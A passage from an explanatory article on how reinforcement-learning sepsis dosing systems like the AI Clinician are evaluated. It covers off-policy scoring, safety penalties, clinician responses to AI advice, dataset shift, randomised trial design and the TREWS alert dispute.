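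This is a problem for the hopes placed in the AI Clinician. In their reply to Jeter's group, Komorowski and colleagues wrote that algorithms "may point towards treatment patterns that are new or infrequent". Algorithms may find such patterns, but the less often doctors have followed a pattern, the less evidence the records contain about whether it works. A modest change, such as starting a vasopressor slightly earlier in patients for whom doctors already disagree about the timing, is easier to assess than a new strategy for the whole stay.

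### Whether newer scores can rank policies

Sun and Tang compared time blocks of one, two, four and eight hours using 18,377 intensive care stays, with a reward of 100 for survival and 0 for death. Shorter blocks capture rapid changes better, as Jeter's group wanted, but they add decisions at which the policy and the doctors can differ. The effective sample size reached more than 350 with eight-hour blocks but only about 80 with one-hour blocks. Across the candidate policies, scores were close to 100 when the effective sample was small and fell as it grew. One policy scored 96.88, well above the doctors' 94.09, with an effective sample of about two patients.

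The ranking also depended on the scoring method. Sun and Tang compared importance sampling with fitted Q evaluation, which trains a model to predict the final reward from each state and action, then applies that model to the actions the new policy would choose. In one comparison of four policies on one-hour records, the policy learned from four-hour blocks ranked last by importance sampling, at 90.62, and first by fitted Q evaluation, at 96.43. Sun and Tang favoured blocks of one or two hours, which gave good and stable scores in the steadier of their two learning set-ups. They cautioned that the learned policies' doses differed substantially from the doctors'.

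*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* used a simulated trial to show that policies trained on evenly spaced decisions may adapt poorly to the irregular timing of decisions in hospitals. Standard evaluation did not detect this weakness when the test records had the same even spacing, so a policy with this weakness could seem ready for a clinical trial.

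A favourable result can rest on very little evidence, as a system from November 2026 shows. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose doses and a separate model choose among them by estimated long-term value. On 500 held-out patients, a doubly robust estimate put the system 0.214 above the doctors, on a scale from −1 for death to +1 for survival. If the length of stay didn't change, mortality would fall from 15% to about 4%, an extraordinary gain from adjusting only fluid and vasopressors.

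The effective sample size was only about one or two patients for every policy listed except the doctors' own. Pei and colleagues were reassured that fitted Q evaluation also favoured their system, but the doubly robust estimate was built on the same fitted models, so the two could share an error. For a random policy and one modelled on the AI Clinician, the two methods gave results of opposite sign. The reported confidence interval also treated the fitted models as fixed, so it left out the uncertainty in them.

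Larger databases don't necessarily solve this. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke, using data from 44,894 patients. The effective sample size was only 93.6, or 0.21% of the patients, so the study ruled out importance sampling. Scoring a policy by the values it had learned in training was no substitute, because the estimates were 5 to 131 times larger than those from fitted Q evaluation.

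Another approach is to run the new policy on simulated patients. *EHR-MPC* (2026) does this for sepsis with a "digital twin", a model that generates a patient's likely course under different treatments. This doesn't require real patients whose treatment matched the policy, so the effective sample size is no longer a limit, but the score is only as accurate as the model. If the policy also uses that model to plan treatments, it may choose ones the model wrongly predicts will work, and its score will then be too high.

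Policies trained on different rewards are even harder to compare. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) points out that standard off-policy evaluation assumes a single reward, so it cannot compare such policies fairly. The study instead measured whether patients did better when their treatment was closer to each policy's recommendations. This gives all the policies a common measure, but it is open to the same objection as the AI Clinician's dose charts unless the analysis fully accounts for how ill the patients were.

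Simulators are more useful for testing the scoring methods, because researchers can run a policy in them and learn its true value. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) did this in two sepsis simulators. Ordinary importance sampling gave estimates that varied too widely in both. DualDICE, which avoids multiplying long chains of ratios by estimating how often a policy would lead to each state, gave stable but wrong estimates. It scored a policy at about 0 in the first simulator, where the true value was −0.27, and at about 0.07 in the second, where the true value was 0.83. The study's own variant of importance sampling had small errors in both. This is progress on the statistical problem, but the first simulator involved only five decisions per patient and 720 possible states, while real stays are longer and real records describe the patient less completely.

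The records may also contain too little information about doses for any method to rank policies well. In *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) trained 81 models on data from 33,779 intensive care patients to predict changes in the severity of their illness over the next 6 to 18 hours. Models given the doses that patients went on to receive predicted hardly better than models without them. Replacing the true doses with zeros, or with other patients' doses, also made little difference to the error. Doctors did vary their doses, so Park and colleagues suggested that the variation may have been too small to change outcomes measurably. They accepted that their models might have failed to use the dose information, and they did not test effects on survival at 90 days.

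## What is needed before such advice reaches patients

In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the AI Clinician needed prospective testing, meaning tests on new patients as doctors treat them, before anyone used it clinically. They had never argued that scores from old records were enough, and they expressed surprise that critics had judged basic research as if it were a finished medical product. Imperial BRC (2018), a research centre at Imperial College, had already announced trials in UK hospitals as the next step.

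### The silent hospital test

IEEE Spectrum reported in 2018 that the team would run the system on live hospital records, hide its advice from doctors, and check whether patients did better when their doctors happened to choose the same treatment. A silent test puts no patient at risk, and it can show whether the data arrive on time and whether the advice looks sensible. It can't show that the advice saves lives, because the comparison would have the same confounding as one based on old records.

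In the study it eventually designed, called XP1, the team put more weight on what doctors thought of the advice. According to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, an ethics committee gave the study a favourable opinion in January 2022 for testing at two National Health Service trusts. Under the plan in MedPath's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, doctors who were not treating the patient would name a dose, see the system's dose, and name a dose again. They would also rate the system's dose on a five-point scale from "certainly too low" to "certainly too high". The team would record how often the necessary data were available and how often the software froze or dropped out.

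In a second study, XP2, the system was to run in real time at the bedside in four London intensive care units. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* describes XP1 in the past tense, as a test in which off-duty doctors reviewed batches of patient data. It presents XP2 as preparation for a large randomised trial, with a target of 64 participants, including both doctors and patients. XP2 was due to finish in June 2023. Another copy of the registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2*, lists the study's status as unknown and the entry's last update as February 2023.

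Neither study appears to have published results by late 2026. Eight years after the AI Clinician paper, there seems to be no public evidence of how the system performs on patients in a working hospital. A registry entry that hasn't been updated doesn't mean that XP2 never ran or that XP1 went badly.

### Teaching the system to avoid dangerous doses

Festor, Jia and colleagues on the Imperial team addressed safety in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). They borrowed a method from safety engineering, in which engineers list the hazards first and then test the system against each one. Sepsis has no agreed correct dose, so they asked clinicians to define four decisions that looked clearly wrong, then counted how often doctors in the Boston database had made them.

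| Patient's condition | Decision counted as unsafe | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | Highest vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Low arterial pressure and low central venous pressure | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Normal arterial pressure, high central venous pressure and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

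Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart. Doctors use it as a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation, though Festor and colleagues called it a poor guide.

The original AI Clinician made fewer unsafe choices than doctors in three of the four situations. In the third, the difference was not statistically significant. Across all 984,269 decision points, doctors made 21,489 unsafe decisions and the system recommended 20,079, which the study reports as a 6% reduction.

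Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe decision, chosen by trial and error. Unsafe recommendations fell to 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors' total. The new version recommended low doses of vasopressor more often, probably for patients whose low blood pressure the first version would have left untreated.

That still leaves almost 19,000 recommendations that the team's own experts had defined as dangerous. The penalty discourages unsafe actions but doesn't rule them out. On the original scale of −100 to +100, a 30-point penalty equals a difference of 15 percentage points in the chance of survival, so the program will still recommend an unsafe action if it estimates that the benefit is larger than that. Software could block the four decisions entirely, but doctors sometimes make them on purpose. For example, patients with one kind of brain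 haemorrhage may need unusually high blood pressure.

Some of the doctors' unsafe decisions were probably deliberate. Doctors tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise fairly well. The data also included some dying patients, despite efforts to exclude them. Both would make the doctors look more careless than they were. The study also did not examine whether patients fared worse after an unsafe decision.

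Festor and colleagues concluded that retraining had reduced performance only slightly, because the policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, while the doctors scored 0. These scores are hard to believe, because on the original scale 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived and 0 would mean that half of them died, but mortality in the original data was about 22%. The hazard counts are more useful because they describe what the system would advise and do not depend on guessing what would happen next.

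### What doctors do with the advice

The AI Clinician's developers have always said that a doctor would make the final decision. Habli and colleagues explain why this safeguard is incomplete. A doctor can reject a recommendation but can't see exactly how the system reached it, or change how it weighs the evidence. Doctors must therefore either work out the right dose themselves, in which case the system adds little, or accept its dose without being able to check it. A heavy workload and a habit of relying on automation make them more likely to accept it.

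A doctor can easily catch some errors, such as a recommendation to give more fluid to a patient who is visibly swollen with it. The system may make this error because no device records the fluid patients lose through their skin and breath. A wrong but plausible dose is harder to catch, because experienced doctors disagree about the right dose.

Nagendran and colleagues measured how much the advice influences the doses doctors choose. They showed 86 intensive care doctors patient cases on a computer and asked for a fluid dose and a vasopressor dose for the next hour. For some cases the doctors saw only the patient's data. For others they also saw the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or that recommendation with an explanation. The explanation listed the five readings that best matched the typical patient in the same state.

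Doctors who saw the AI's dose prescribed fluid at a rate that differed from the rate chosen without advice by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, or more than two litres over a full day. Seeing other doctors' doses produced a smaller shift of 70 millilitres an hour, which was not statistically significant. Adding an explanation to the AI's dose changed little, with a shift of 85 millilitres an hour. Doctors who called the explanations useful were no more likely to follow the explained advice, so asking doctors is a poor way to find out whether an explanation helps.

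The advice also did not reliably make doctors' doses more similar. Their doses varied less when the recommendation was lower than their usual practice, but more when it was higher. This matters because the AI Clinician's developers hoped the system would reduce the wide variation in sepsis treatment.

The cases had no agreed right answer, so the experiment could not show whether the advice improved the doses. It did show that the advice influences doctors, so it matters whether they notice when it is bad. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients. The researchers wrote the "AI" advice themselves and made it unsafe for two of the six, with extreme overdoses or underdoses.

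The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations from reaching the patient. Counting those who asked for a second opinion raises the figure to 92%. They would also have stopped 29% of the safe ones. Scripted comments from the nurse changed their minds only 5% of the time.

This is mostly reassuring, but the errors were gross, the doctors had no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively. Even so, they would have let through about one in six unsafe recommendations. Eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors also give some reason for concern, because these doctors looked longer at unsafe advice but did not go back to the monitor or the chart to work out what was wrong with it.

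Advice can also help a doctor who doesn't follow it. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), which Saria co-authored, tested this. The team's AI system improved on doctors' decisions overall in a check against the records of 6,928 patients, but it did significantly worse in complex cases. The team then gave 228 American critical care physicians the system's imperfect advice on six complex decisions.

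Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the treatment rated optimal in the study 56.3% of the time. Always following the advice would have led to that treatment 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw less prescriptive advice chose it in 42.9% of decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues think a definite recommendation, even a weak one, prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment.

These physicians neither ignored the advice nor accepted it blindly, which partly resolves the dilemma that Habli and colleagues describe. The quality of the advice did not predict the quality of the decisions, so testing an algorithm alone can be misleading. The comparison with blind obedience does not show whether, or by how much, the physicians did better than they would have with no advice.

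### When the hospital differs from the training data

The AI Clinician learned from patients in Boston between 2001 and 2012, and its developers wanted to use it in London in the 2020s. Such a change of setting can cause dataset shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. The difference can come from the patients, the way a hospital records their condition, or the treatment they receive.

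Patients can differ a good deal between hospitals. *Transportability and Implementation Challenges* (2022) examined how an early warning score transfers between hospitals on two continents. Among patients with sepsis, 31.3% in a Dutch hospital had septic shock, compared with 23.3% in the Boston database. The time before shock began also differed. Patients can also change within one hospital. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) gives the example of the COVID-19 pandemic, which changed the mix of patients in unexpected ways.

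Differences in doctors' habits can do more damage, because they can reverse what a program learns. In the earlier invented example, doctors gave the high dose mostly to sicker patients, so recorded mortality was 42% with the high dose and 28% with the low one. At a hospital with the same kinds of patients, where doctors chose doses of the same drug without regard to severity, mortality would be 30% with the high dose and 40% with the low one. A program would learn to recommend the low dose from the first hospital's records and the high dose from the second's.

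Dosing systems like the AI Clinician can also go out of date. The AI Clinician relies on a table of probabilities for how patients move between states, based on everything their hospitals did, including antibiotics and surgery, although the system's own actions cover only fluid and vasopressors. If the rest of sepsis care improves, the table will be out of date even for new patients whose readings are identical to those of earlier patients. The system would not flag the problem, since it assigns every new patient to the nearest of its 750 states, however poor the match.

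Failures in a warning system are fairly easy to detect, because doctors can later establish who had sepsis. Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, report an independent check of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used alert. The model caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Nobody can run the same check on a dosing system, because nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared on the other dose.

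Habli and colleagues argue that hospitals should keep collecting safety evidence while a system is in use, rather than treating safety as something developers establish once, before release. One reason is that the system changes how doctors work, which undermines the assumptions behind the original safety case.

### Why trials of average strategies don't test individual advice

Randomised trials avoid confounding, and researchers have run several on blood pressure and fluids in sepsis. Most compare two rules, each applied to everyone in one group, such as a higher and a lower pressure target. Because the trials of pressure targets found no difference in mortality, Komorowski and colleagues inferred that patients probably need individual targets that change over time.

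That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the trials. Suppose restricting fluid lowers mortality from 30% to 20% in half of all patients and raises it from 20% to 30% in the other half. A trial would find 25% mortality in both arms. A system that correctly identified the two kinds of patient would lower mortality to 20%, while one that reversed them would raise it to 30%. The trial would give the same result if fluid made no difference to anyone, and then no system could help.

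A trial can test individualized treatment by randomizing the whole strategy. Martin-Loeches and Zhang describe one that did so without AI, ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2. Doctors in one group adjusted treatment for early septic shock according to each patient's capillary refill time. The trial compared 1,467 patients on a combined measure of death, time on life support and time in hospital. The individualized strategy won 1.16 comparisons for every one it lost (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.33). Most of the benefit came from shorter life support, and mortality did not differ significantly.

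A trial of the AI Clinician could likewise assign patients at random to care with or without its advice. It would need to be large, because the advice can only help patients whose treatment it changes. Suppose 22.5% of patients die under usual care and the advice lowers this by 5 percentage points among those whose treatment changes. If the advice changed everyone's treatment, a trial with about 1,000 patients in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. If doctors already agreed with the advice or overruled it in 70% of patients, the difference between the groups would shrink to 1.5 points, and the trial would need about 12,000 patients in each group for the same chance.

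Trials can also randomise doctors. Clinical Trials Arena reported in 2026 on a trial that randomised 66 physicians, who treated 301 patients, to test near-real-time feedback from a language model. The feedback was about whether the physicians had followed a standard sepsis protocol, so the trial did not test a learned dosing policy.

Martin-Loeches and Zhang propose testing systems that recommend treatment in four stages. Developers would first test the system on data from other places and later years, then run it without showing doctors its advice. Next, they would run a small live study, recording how often doctors overrule the advice and why. They would compare the system with usual care in a randomised trial only after completing these steps.

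### The dispute over Saria's sepsis alert

Saria's own work shows that a prospective study can leave much unsettled if it is not randomised. Her group at Johns Hopkins developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which alerts staff that a patient may have sepsis; the staff then decide on treatment. In 2022 her colleague Roy Adams and others published a study of its use in five hospitals over two years. Hadweh and colleagues give the number of patient encounters as more than 590,000.

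The main result compared patients whose alert a doctor or nurse confirmed within three hours with patients whose alert was not confirmed in that time. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the first group. Because every patient in the comparison had an alert, the study did not measure the algorithm's own effect on mortality. Scientific American nevertheless reported that the algorithm had cut hospital mortality from sepsis by 18%.

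Critics objected that staff who respond quickly to an alert may differ in other ways that affect survival. For example, a nurse who is already at the bedside can confirm the alert at once, and would probably have started treatment early even without it. They used records of more than 650,000 encounters in two other health systems to argue that the failure to adjust for such differences in care had probably biased the result severely. They also pointed out that patients with sepsis whom the alert had missed died less often than those whose alerts were confirmed promptly. This point is weaker, because the missed patients may have been less ill.

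The TREWS team replied that the critics' assumptions about how staff behave were unrealistic and did not match the study's data. Both sides had commercial interests, though these do not show who is right. Two of the critics had co-founded a university start-up and advised it, while Saria ran Bayesian Health. The critics are right that the study did not randomise which patients had the alert, but their analysis used other hospitals' records, so it could not measure the bias at the five hospitals in the study. Adams and his colleagues had themselves called for large randomised trials to confirm their findings.

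US regulators cleared Bayesian Health's sepsis monitor in May 2026, which moved this kind of alert further into ordinary use. The clearance does not cover systems that recommend doses. A bad dose recommendation can harm a patient directly and is much harder to recognise afterwards than a bad alert.
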